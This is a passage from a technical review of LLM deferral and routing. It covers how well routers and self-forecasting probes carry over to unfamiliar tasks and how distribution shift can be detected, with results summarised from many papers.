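The team has no spare capacity once one case in eight is harder. If all cases are harder for five working days, the backlog reaches 1,750, and a newly deferred case waits almost six working days. After traffic returns to normal, the team can handle only 50 extra cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes another 35 working days.

The operator could lower the threshold until the team could handle the deferrals, but accuracy would fall. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 in a version of the cascade with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second stage. That version deferred 28.5% of new JudgeBench pairs, close to what the team in the example could handle, and was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. If human reviewers were about as accurate as that model, the lower threshold would produce roughly 48 more wrong answers a day than reviewing everything.

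Reviewers could also work faster, but at 650 cases a day they would have less than half the usual time for each one. If this made them less accurate, *p*₂ would fall for every case in the queue, and deferring a case would help less on days with more deferrals.

Once the review team is full, a fixed penalty per review is too low, because each additional case displaces another. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, capping the deferral rate is equivalent to applying some penalty *c* to each deferral. If the team can do only 300 reviews and more cases compete for them, that penalty has to rise until only the 300 cases with the largest expected gain are deferred. A first-come, first-served queue ignores expected gain, so some reviews go to cases where the person is no more likely to be right than the model.

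## Do routers still pick well on tasks they were not trained on?

A router receives only the query, so it has to use the models' results on earlier queries to predict how well each model would answer. If the new queries belong to a task missing from the router's training data, those predictions may be wrong for every model.

### How a trained router chooses

Router training starts from a set of prompts that every available model has answered. Each answer has a reward between 0 and 1 for its quality and a cost in dollars. An encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a new prompt, the router uses the embedding to estimate each model's reward and cost, then picks the model with the highest

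estimated reward − λ × estimated cost

This difference is the utility. A right answer is worth 1/λ dollars, where λ is the cost penalty. The table shows an invented prompt and three models.

| Model | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | Utility, λ = 0 | Utility, λ = 20 | Utility, λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | $0.0002 | 0.60 | 0.596 | 0.56 |
| Medium | 0.75 | $0.002 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
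| Large | 0.85 | $0.01 | 0.85 | 0.65 | −1.15 |

The router picks the large model if cost doesn't matter, the medium one if a right answer is worth five cents, and the small one if a right answer is worth half a cent.

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour routing, estimates each model's reward and cost on a new prompt by averaging its rewards and costs on the 100 closest training prompts. Other routers train a regression or a small neural network. The choice of method makes little difference on tasks the routers were trained on. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), twelve routers scored between 0.804 and 0.821 with no cost penalty, and the nearest-neighbour router was within 0.001 of the best.

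*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi et al., 2024) introduced early and influential routers that choose between two classes of model, strong and weak. Ong and colleagues trained them on about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The routers estimate the chance that the strong model would give the better answer and call that model if the chance reaches a threshold. The paper reported that this could cut costs by more than half without lowering quality, and that the routers carried over to new data and new pairs of models. However, some of the tests were close to the training data, because some routers were also trained on about 1,500 questions from MMLU, one of the main tests.

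A later study, *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), found that routers of this kind depend heavily on topic words. Adding maths or coding keywords to queries that had gone to the weaker model switched an average of 98% of them to the stronger one. The researchers attribute this to training data in which most maths and coding prompts were labelled in favour of the strong model.

### The single model a router has to beat

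Instead of using a router, an operator can test every model on the training tasks and always call the one with the highest average utility. This best single model is the main baseline, because a router that cannot beat it adds complexity for no gain. Comparing routers only with each other or with random choice may not reveal whether they beat this baseline.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on two benchmarks. RouterBench has 34,771 prompts from seven datasets, with recorded answers from 11 models. SPROUT has 43,887 prompts from six datasets, with answers from 13 models. Each dataset counts as one task family, and RouterBench's include MMLU, GSM8K (maths problems) and MBPP (programming problems). The scores below are utilities averaged over 13 cost penalties from 0 to 500.

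When the training data included every family, nearest-neighbour routing beat the best single model on both benchmarks. On RouterBench, 95.5% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own family, compared with about 30% of randomly chosen prompts. The router therefore did little more than identify the prompt's family and call the model that did best on it. A rule that did this using the true family label achieved about three quarters of the router's gain over the best single model.

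Torti and colleagues then removed one family at a time from the training data and routed its prompts using only the other families.

| Benchmark and test | Best single model | Nearest neighbours, text embedding | Nearest neighbours, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, familiar families | 0.6994 | 0.7282 | 0.7352 |
| RouterBench, held-out families | 0.6618 | 0.6615 | 0.7007 |
| SPROUT, familiar families | 0.7868 | 0.8187 | 0.8206 |
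| SPROUT, held-out families | 0.7575 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |

The whole gain disappeared with the text embedding. On RouterBench, nearest-neighbour routing and the best single model nearly tied overall, but the results differed greatly between penalties. Routing scored 0.62 against the single model's 0.54 at a penalty of 50, but 0.51 against 0.60 at a penalty of 100.

The baseline, the best single model, also scored lower on unfamiliar task families when cost was penalized, because an operator has to choose that model using other tasks. On RouterBench, at a cost penalty of 50, its score fell from 0.654 on familiar families to 0.545 on unfamiliar ones. With no cost penalty, it scored 0.792 on both.

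### Why the nearest prompts were the wrong guide

When a prompt's own family was missing, a single other family supplied 78.4% of its neighbours on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. The router therefore still mostly chose the model that worked for one family, but that model might not be the right one for the prompt.

To check this, Torti and colleagues used each training family separately to predict how the models' utilities would differ on the held-out prompts. On RouterBench, the family that predicted best also supplied the most neighbours in only 7 of 91 combinations of held-out family and penalty. Picking one of the six remaining families at random would match in about 15. On SPROUT, the two matched in 21 of 78 combinations, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The combinations are not independent, since the same families recur at every penalty, but similarity in meaning was clearly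 a poor guide to which results to copy.

With the text embedding, the neighbours of GSM8K's maths problems came mainly from MMLU, whose questions are multiple-choice. MMLU results can be misleading about which model is good at maths, and also about cost, because a worked solution is usually longer than the choice of a letter.

The last column of the table comes from the same nearest-neighbour method, but with a hidden state in place of the text embedding. A hidden state is the list of numbers inside a language model at one stage of its processing. Torti and colleagues ran each prompt through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the hidden state of the last token. The router could not choose Qwen, so this method differs from probes that extract a model's prediction of its own success.

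With hidden states, GSM8K's neighbours came mainly from programming problems and chat prompts, which also need written-out answers. Across RouterBench, hidden states raised the share of neighbours with the same answer format as the prompt (multiple-choice or free-form) from 76.4% to 99.9%. Restricting the text embedding to neighbours with the same format raised its score from 0.6615 to 0.6974, which is 92% of the gain from hidden states. On SPROUT, the same restriction achieved only 27% of the gain, so answer format explains only part of it.

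Better cost estimates accounted for much of the improvement on RouterBench. The score rose to 0.6965 when Torti and colleagues took only the cost estimates from the hidden-state neighbours, and to 0.6754 when they took only the reward estimates. On SPROUT the reward estimates mattered more. A router can therefore fail on a new task because its cost estimates are wrong, even if it correctly predicts which model is more accurate.

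The gain was also uneven, with nearly 90% of it coming from GSM8K, which makes up 21% of RouterBench's prompts. On SPROUT, using hidden states lowered the score on MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, from 0.550 to 0.515. The researchers chose layer 21 using earlier RouterBench results, which could have favoured it, but with nearest-neighbour routing, hidden states beat the text embedding at all 14 layers they tested.

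Relying on the closest prompts was itself part of the problem. Torti and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate which training families a prompt resembled, then averaged each model's results over all families, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. With the original text embedding, this method scored 0.7006 on RouterBench, almost the same as nearest neighbours with hidden states. On SPROUT it scored 0.7603, only slightly above the best single model.

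Patel, Jali and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar idea earlier in *ProxRouter*. A standard clustering router groups the training prompts and uses only the group closest to the new prompt. ProxRouter averages over all the groups. It gives more weight to large, compact groups, and the weight falls exponentially with distance from the new prompt. It treats every prompt this way, so it doesn't need to detect unfamiliar ones.

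In tests with 14 models and 10 datasets, Patel and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour router was up to 15% less accurate on new tasks than a router trained on all the tasks, at the same cost. ProxRouter recovered part of this loss. Torti and colleagues tested the clustering version of ProxRouter. With the text embedding, it scored 0.6764 on RouterBench, beating the best single model, and 0.7483 on SPROUT, where it did not. With hidden states, it beat the best single model on both.

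### When only accuracy matters

With no cost penalty, none of the routers that Torti and colleagues tested beat the best single model on held-out task families. On RouterBench, several tied with it at 0.792, probably because they sent nearly every prompt to that model. A perfect router, choosing with hindsight, would have scored 0.919.

The shift does not fully explain this, because even on familiar RouterBench families nearest-neighbour routing was only 0.0003 ahead with no penalty. The evidence of harm is clearer on SPROUT, where nearest-neighbour routing with the text embedding scored 2.3 points more than the best single model on familiar families but 4.1 points less on held-out ones. With hidden states, it was still 2.0 points behind on held-out families.

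To beat the best model on accuracy alone, a router must find prompts that this model gets wrong and a generally weaker model gets right. Torti and colleagues point out that some of these cases may be luck, since the benchmarks record only one response from each model to each prompt. Saving money is easier, because the router only needs to find prompts on which a cheaper model does about as well.

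All 11 RouterBench models date from 2023. A router could gain more or less from choosing among newer models, depending on how much their strengths differ.

### Routers that beat the largest model

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a router called BARP did better on new tasks. Two older routers in the comparison, RouterDC and GraphRouter, need every model's score on every training prompt. BARP tries one model per prompt, receives that model's score and cost, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that turn out well. Wei and colleagues simulated this with benchmark records. In real use, the score would often be missing because nobody has checked the answer.

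The routers were trained on five tasks and tested on three others: MBPP, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and HotpotQA (multi-step questions). The baseline is the largest model, because it had the highest average score of any single model on the training tasks. The table gives scores in percent.

| Method | Average, familiar tasks | MBPP | HellaSwag | HotpotQA | Average, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
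| Smallest model | 34.5 | 34.4 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| Largest model | 70.9 | 68.6 | 84.0 | 40.9 | 64.5 |
| RouterDC | 63.7 | 39.1 | 69.6 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| GraphRouter | 65.4 | 64.3 | 70.9 | 22.2 | 52.5 |
| BARP | 73.6 | 68.2 | 83.7 | 46.3 | 66.1 |

On HotpotQA, the two older routers, GraphRouter and RouterDC, did worse than always calling the smallest model. They were already behind the largest model on tasks they were trained on, but the gap grew from 5 to 12 points for GraphRouter and from 7 to 20 points for RouterDC.

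BARP's lead over the largest model on new tasks comes entirely from HotpotQA. Its training data included Natural Questions, a similar set of factual questions with short answers, on which BARP scored 43.0% and the largest model 29.2%. The router probably learned which models were good at short factual questions, which helped it on HotpotQA. On programming and passage completion, which are further from its training tasks, it was slightly behind the largest model. Coming close to that model's accuracy can still be worthwhile, because BARP's average cost over all eight tasks was a seventh as high.

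*Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) achieved a larger gain with a different design. Its router is itself a small language model that can reason about a question, send parts of it to other models up to four times, and combine the replies. The researchers trained it on 14,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested it on those and five other datasets. The next table shows average results for the version built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. An answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference. The other routers pass the chosen model's reply to the same small model, which writes the final answer.

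| Method | Two familiar datasets | Five new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Always the largest model | 28.7% | 35.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| GraphRouter | 25.5% | 31.4% |
| RouterDC | 26.1% | 33.5% |
| Router-R1 | 37.0% | 43.5% |

When Zhang and colleagues set the cost penalty to zero, Router-R1 scored 8 points higher than the largest model, both on the datasets it was trained on and on new ones. It also worked without retraining when they added two new models to its list of choices.

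The five new datasets were all factual question answering, like the training data, so the result is evidence of transfer to similar tasks but not to programming or maths. Better choice of model is only one possible reason for the gain. Router-R1 can also call several models on one question, and its training rewarded answers in the exact form the test requires. On four of the datasets, its lead over an untrained small model prompted to choose was 8.6 points on exact matches, but only 5.1 points on a measure that gives partial credit for shared words.

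### Holding out whole domains

*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) tested routers on more varied tasks, using 20 small language models and 11,481 queries from 15 datasets. Its router first uses Jev, the decision model described earlier, to answer 16 questions about the query, such as whether it needs mathematical reasoning and how many constraints the answer must satisfy. A second model uses the resulting 40 probabilities to predict each language model's score.

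With all datasets in the training data, SeLMRoute averaged 72.6% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the best single model, Qwen3-8B. Perifanis and colleagues then held out one dataset at a time, and then one whole domain at a time, such as all the maths or all the code. They also tried other inputs to the router.

| Input to the router | Dataset held out | Domain held out |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 probabilities | 67.0% | 65.7% |
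| The 40 probabilities and statistics derived from them | 67.3% | 65.4% |
| Text embedding | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Word frequencies | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Domain label only | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Every result is below the 69.2% for Qwen3-8B. That baseline may be too strong, though, since an operator who had never tested the models on the new domain might not have chosen Qwen3-8B. The last row gives an idea of how much this could matter. Its router uses only the domain label, so it must send every query in a new domain to the same model. Its choices, made without results from the new domain, averaged 65.6%.

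The text embedding still improved on that lower figure by 1.7 points, but the answers to the 16 questions added almost nothing. Jev could still identify unfamiliar queries that needed mathematical reasoning, but the router had no results from maths tasks showing which model was good at them.

Perifanis and colleagues also tried rejecting queries when Jev's answers were too uncertain. On familiar tasks, this uncertainty was slightly better at identifying poor routing decisions than the gap between the router's top predictions, with an AURC of 0.090 compared with 0.097. But a threshold set on familiar data rejected only 3.2% of queries from held-out domains, and average accuracy on the rest was 65.38%, compared with 65.32% without rejection. Jev's uncertainty is about what a query requires, so it can be low even when the router has no evidence about which model to choose.

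## Does a model's own forecast of success carry over to new tasks?

A router predicts from outside the model whether it will answer a query correctly, using results on earlier queries. The model itself might be a better source, since its own knowledge decides whether it succeeds. One way to get a forecast before the model answers is to describe the task and ask it for a probability of success. The other is to train a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading the question) into a score, using questions it has already got right or wrong. Either forecast would let a system defer before the model attempts an answer.

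### An early trained forecast

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model that gave the probability of "I know" at the last token of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model.

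The table compares the largest model's forecasts after training on trivia alone with its forecasts after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python functions. AUROC here measures how well the forecasts separate questions the model usually gets right from ones it usually gets wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

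| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained forecasts ranked questions even better than they did on trivia. Their values were poor, but a new threshold could have fixed most of that. On story completion, both the ranking and the values were poor, and the forecasts were so low throughout that always forecasting 50% would have been more accurate.

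Most forecast errors on new tasks were underestimates, so a threshold set on trivia would have made the model defer too often. Training on four tasks improved how the forecasts ranked questions from GSM8K, which was not one of the four, but made those forecasts overconfident. With overconfident forecasts, the risk was that wrong answers would go undetected.

### From trivia to cities, medals and sums

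Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a much simpler probe and left the models themselves unchanged. They recorded the activations *h* at one layer after the last token of each question, then let the model answer. They averaged the activations over the questions it got right (*m*₁) and over those it got wrong (*m*₀). The probe is the direction from one average to the other, *w* = *m*₁ − *m*₀. With *m* as the midpoint of the two averages, the score of a new question is

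(*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |*w*| is the length of *w*. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (4, 3) on right answers and (1, −1) on wrong ones. Then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with activations (4, 2) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.7, which puts it on the side of the right answers.

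If the first activation were 2 lower and the second 1 lower for every question in a new domain, every score would fall by (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. The order of the questions would stay the same, but the question that scored 1.7 would score −0.3, below a threshold of zero.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the probes with each model's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100, and with a classifier whose only input was a text embedding of the question. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models.

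| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (in-distribution) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The text embedding did slightly better on trivia, but the probe did much better on other factual questions and on sums such as 5 plus 2. The text embedding, the probe and stated confidence were all of little use on GSM8K, where the model has to work through several steps. Stated confidence was usually poor on the other tasks too. The one clear exception was Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, whose stated confidence scored 0.913 on sums, compared with 0.835 for its probe.

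The thresholds carried over less well than the ranking. Ministral 8B's probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on city questions, but its threshold from trivia classified only 50.0% of them correctly as future successes or failures. With that AUROC, the best threshold would classify about 76% correctly if right and wrong answers were equally common and their scores followed bell curves of equal width. A probe and threshold trained on city questions classified 77.4% correctly. On GSM8K, the trivia thresholds for all six models were between 50.0% and 50.3% accurate, probably because nearly every question fell on the same side of the threshold.

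Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that training a probe on about 2,560 trivia questions was enough to match one trained on the full set. An operator with some labelled examples of a new task could therefore try retraining the probe as well as moving its threshold.

### Success probes for maths and code

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly to predict success on maths and code. Each probe calculates a weighted sum, *s*, of the activations and converts it into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*). The researchers fitted the weights to past successes and failures, with a penalty for large weights. They used validation data to choose the layer, token position and penalty strength, and to rescale the probabilities.

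They then used these forecasts to route each maths problem to one of two 7-billion-parameter models or to GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium or high reasoning effort. Like the earlier routers, this one picked the option with the highest estimated success minus a penalty for cost. Each option generated five answers, and a majority vote decided the final one.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS at high effort was 92.0% accurate and cost $40.00. The router was 92.1% accurate and cost $12.56, which is 69% less. But GPT-OSS at medium effort was 91.4% accurate and cost $11.78, so always using it would have saved slightly more than the router for a small loss of accuracy. With a different cost penalty, the router reached 91.7% for $10.35, a modest improvement on medium effort in both accuracy and cost.

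On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the router matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy at about a third lower cost, but the test had only 30 problems. On GSM8K, it at best matched the accuracy of the better 7-billion-parameter model, at a slightly higher cost. These comparisons use a cost penalty chosen from the test results, whereas an operator would have to choose it in advance.

Changing how the model answers had mixed effects. On MATH, probes for two Qwen maths models predicted the success of a single answer almost exactly as well as the success of a majority vote over five answers. But Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a new probe for each setting, so this does not show that an existing probe would still work after the change.

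More reasoning seemed to make success harder to predict. For GPT-OSS, average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, although accuracy rose. Much of that drop comes from the 30 AIME problems. AUROC barely changed on the 5,000 MATH test problems (0.848 at low effort, 0.855 at high), but it fell from 0.793 to 0.691 on nearly 3,000 problems from the AMC, a competition for school students. Success may be harder to predict at high effort because the outcome of a long chain of reasoning is not settled before it starts.

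Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested two models on programming problems in Python, C++ and Java. Most of their signals come from a program the model has already written, but one probe uses only the problem. They trained this probe on one language and tested it on new problems in another. The next table compares its results with the maths transfers, which are averages over seven combinations of model and reasoning effort.

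| Test | AUROC, trained on the same source | AUROC, trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.832 | 0.685 (GSM8K) |
| GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.688 (MATH) |
| Code, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.891 | 0.755 (another language) |
| Code, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.720 | 0.669 (another language) |

A probe trained on MATH, whose problems are harder and more varied, did almost as well on GSM8K as a probe trained on GSM8K itself. Transfer from GSM8K to MATH was much worse. For GPT-OSS at medium effort, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.540 on MATH, barely better than chance, while a probe trained on MATH scored 0.850. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from maths to code.

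Access to the finished program barely improved Qwen3-Coder's forecast on familiar languages, raising AUROC from 0.891 to 0.895. It helped more on a new language, where AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.795. Campos and colleagues conclude that these signals mostly identify problems the model tends to fail. That is enough for deciding which problems to defer, but it doesn't help much in choosing between several programs for the same problem.

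They also asked the models whether a finished program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. This method performed about equally well when the language changed (0.759 and 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder), but it was well below the trained probes even before the change. Changing the benchmark hurt the performance of some probes more. A probe that examined finished programs scored 0.844 on competition problems when trained on such problems, but 0.697 when trained on practical tasks that call software libraries.

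### Taking away the cues in the answer

A probe that examines a finished answer can learn shortcuts, such as measuring length if short answers in the training data are usually right. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word fitted. They balanced the data so that right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone predicts the label.

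They trained small neural networks as probes on TriviaQA for three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, then tested the probes on two other sets of factual questions. The table gives the average AUROC for these probes and for ordinary probes that directly predict whether the answer is right.

| Test questions | Ordinary labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-distribution) | 0.712 | 0.726 |
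| HaluEval | 0.651 | 0.711 |
| PopQA | 0.589 | 0.634 |

The balanced labels gave better results in five of the six transfers, but on two of the three models the ordinary probes were better on TriviaQA itself. One would expect this if the ordinary probes had learned cues that worked only on TriviaQA.

The design does not fully rule out shortcuts, because a network can learn that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones, and so still use length. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may combine cues in this way. The two kinds of probe also examine different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The PopQA results are harder to interpret because the models often asked for clarification about obscure subjects, and the grading counted this as a wrong answer.

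### Asking an agent whether it will succeed

A good forecast could save many steps of wasted work on a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. Before any attempt, a model could read the code but not run or change it, and then estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed.

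| Model | Average forecast | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.64 |

These forecasts would not support useful deferral. Gemini's were nearly all close to 100%, so a threshold could barely separate the tasks. GPT's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.62. If its forecasts for successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, deferring the half of the tasks with the lowest forecasts would raise the success rate from 35% overall to only about 43% on the rest. Lowering all the forecasts to match the true average would not change that. With 100 tasks, GPT's AUROC is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

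Comparing the three models' forecasts would not have helped much either. At a threshold of 50%, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. A model that perfectly predicted its own success would accept only that half and earn an average of 50 cents per offer, while a model that accepted everything would break even.

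The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts, but those forecasts were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts and its profits rose, although its forecasts were no better at separating tasks it could do from ones it couldn't. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet's improvement depended on learning the result of each attempt, and deployed systems often don't receive that feedback.

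Models' forecasts did not reliably improve once they had started a task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every step on another set of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in Claude Opus 4.5, whose average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much on tasks it went on to solve as on tasks it failed. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may forecast better.

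### Competence, or cues that happen to transfer?

A probe could work on new questions because the model has a general internal signal of whether it can answer. Another possible explanation is that the probe learned cues to topic and difficulty, such as how obscure a name is, that are useful in several datasets. Even the transfer from trivia to sums might be explained this way, because rare names and long numbers both make questions harder.

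Some of the evidence favours a general signal. The trivia probes transferred much better than text embeddings, so they use information that the embeddings lack or that a classifier can't easily extract from them. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions without being told they could, and the probe gave those questions especially low scores. Kadavath and colleagues also found that their model's forecast for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when they gave it the relevant Wikipedia article, which made the answer available without changing the topic.

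On the AMC problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted the model's failures better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did, so difficulty for people is not the whole explanation either.

Other evidence suggests that probes rely on cues rather than one shared signal of competence. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on their smaller datasets, most of the resulting directions were unrelated to each other, which is hard to reconcile with a shared signal. On code, word frequencies predicted success nearly as well as activations for several models, and slightly better for one. Activations also contain much information unrelated to competence, such as the answer format, which helped routers that used hidden states as prompt embeddings.

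Comparing two models on questions that only one of them can answer helps distinguish these explanations. The models should make similar forecasts if they rely on cues to general difficulty, but each should be more confident on the questions it gets right if it relies on a signal of its own competence. Kadavath and colleagues made this comparison with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data.

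| | Questions only model A gets right | Questions only model B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average forecast | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B's average forecast | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident on its own successes, but only by about 6 percentage points. Both the training and the test questions were trivia, so each model could also have learned which trivia topics it was good at. A stronger test would train both forecasts on trivia and compare them on an unfamiliar subject, using questions matched for topic and difficulty. If each forecast was still clearly higher on its own model's successes, cues in the questions could not explain the difference. If the two forecasts ranked the questions in nearly the same order, regardless of which model could answer them, cues would explain most of the transfer.

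## Can a shift be noticed before the errors are counted?

Confidence scores, routers and success forecasts can all become unreliable on new inputs, so operators want a warning when the inputs change. Correct answers often arrive late or never, so the warning often has to rely on the inputs and the model's outputs. A method can use these to try to flag a single odd input, detect a change in a stream of inputs, or estimate the model's accuracy on the new inputs. A method that does one of these well may be useless for another.

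### Flagging one odd input

A common way to flag an odd input is to measure its distance from familiar ones. *SHIFT-JEV* passes 400 familiar examples through the language model and averages the hidden states over the words of each text. It then rescales the resulting vectors and reduces each to 64 values. A new input goes through the same steps, and its distance is measured from its ten nearest neighbours among the 400. The input is flagged as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds the 95th percentile for familiar inputs.

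That rule also flags about one familiar input in 20. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the rule catches 80% of them, about six out of seven flagged inputs will be familiar.

Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, which is a larger problem for deferral. Distance alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one, little or no better than chance. The larger model correctly answered 86% of user requests with new intents, which were easy to recognise as unfamiliar, but only 71% of MMLU questions, which look familiar. Removing the correct option from a question made every answer wrong, but distance flagged none of these questions because their text had not changed and the distance measure ignored the options.

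Adding distance to the learned confidence score increased violations across the three risk budgets tested, from 16 to 20 with the smaller model and from 9 to 19 with the larger. The score had learned from two example shifts that answers to distant inputs tend to be wrong, but this did not hold for the other shifts. Kamath and colleagues found a similar result in question answering, where a detector of out-of-domain questions was a poor guide to which answers to keep.

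### Noticing that a stream has changed

A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over many inputs. It expresses each input's signal, such as its distance, as a number *z* of standard deviations above the familiar average, then updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *z* − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 from each *z* value allows for ordinary variation. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm. If five inputs have *z* values of 0.3, −0.8, 1.9, 2.4 and 1.1, the total is 0 after each of the first two, then 1.4, 3.3 and 3.9, so it passes an alarm level of 3.5 at the fifth input. To set the alarm level, the researchers simulated 200 streams without a shift and chose a value that only 5% of them exceeded.

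A two-sample test compares a recent window of inputs with a reference set. One version counts how often the model predicts each label. Suppose a model normally predicts four news topics equally often, or 12.5 times each on average in a window of 50, but now predicts them 30, 10, 6 and 4 times. The chi-squared statistic squares each difference from 12.5, divides by 12.5 and adds the results, which gives about 34. Without a shift, the statistic would exceed 7.8 in only about 5% of windows.

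The researchers tested these detectors on streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 that were partly or wholly shifted, with 50 streams for each setting. The table shows how often each detector raised the alarm when all the later inputs were shifted. Each cell gives the smaller model's rate first, then the larger model's. The risk score is the learned confidence score reversed, so a high value means a likely error.

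| Detector | New domain | New classes | Changed class frequencies | Changed options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on top probability | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% | 2%, 5% |
| CUSUM on distance | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| CUSUM on risk score | 99%, 97% | 100%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 36%, 20% | 7%, 3% |
| Test on predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% | 6%, 10% |

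The distance and risk-score detectors detected new domains and new classes after an average of 2 to 13 inputs. They still detected at least 91% of these shifts when only half of the later inputs were new. These shifts were abrupt changes between very different datasets, such as from film reviews and news to bank customers' requests. A gradual change would probably take longer to detect.

Every detector based on confidence or distance missed the changes in class frequencies, because each input still resembled familiar ones and the model's confidence did not change. The test on predicted labels detected the changes after about 36 inputs, but this alarm did not necessarily indicate harm. The smaller model was about 90% accurate on the unbalanced news stories, compared with 78.5% on the familiar mixture of tasks. The larger model's accuracy was 91.4% on the familiar mixture, 91.3% on news with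 the milder imbalance and 87.4% on news with the stronger one. News stories are easier than the average familiar task, so a fair test of harm would compare accuracy on unbalanced and balanced news.

False alarms add up in a busy system. At 5,000 queries a day, the volume in the customer-service trial, each detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm per 400 inputs would raise about two false alarms every three days.

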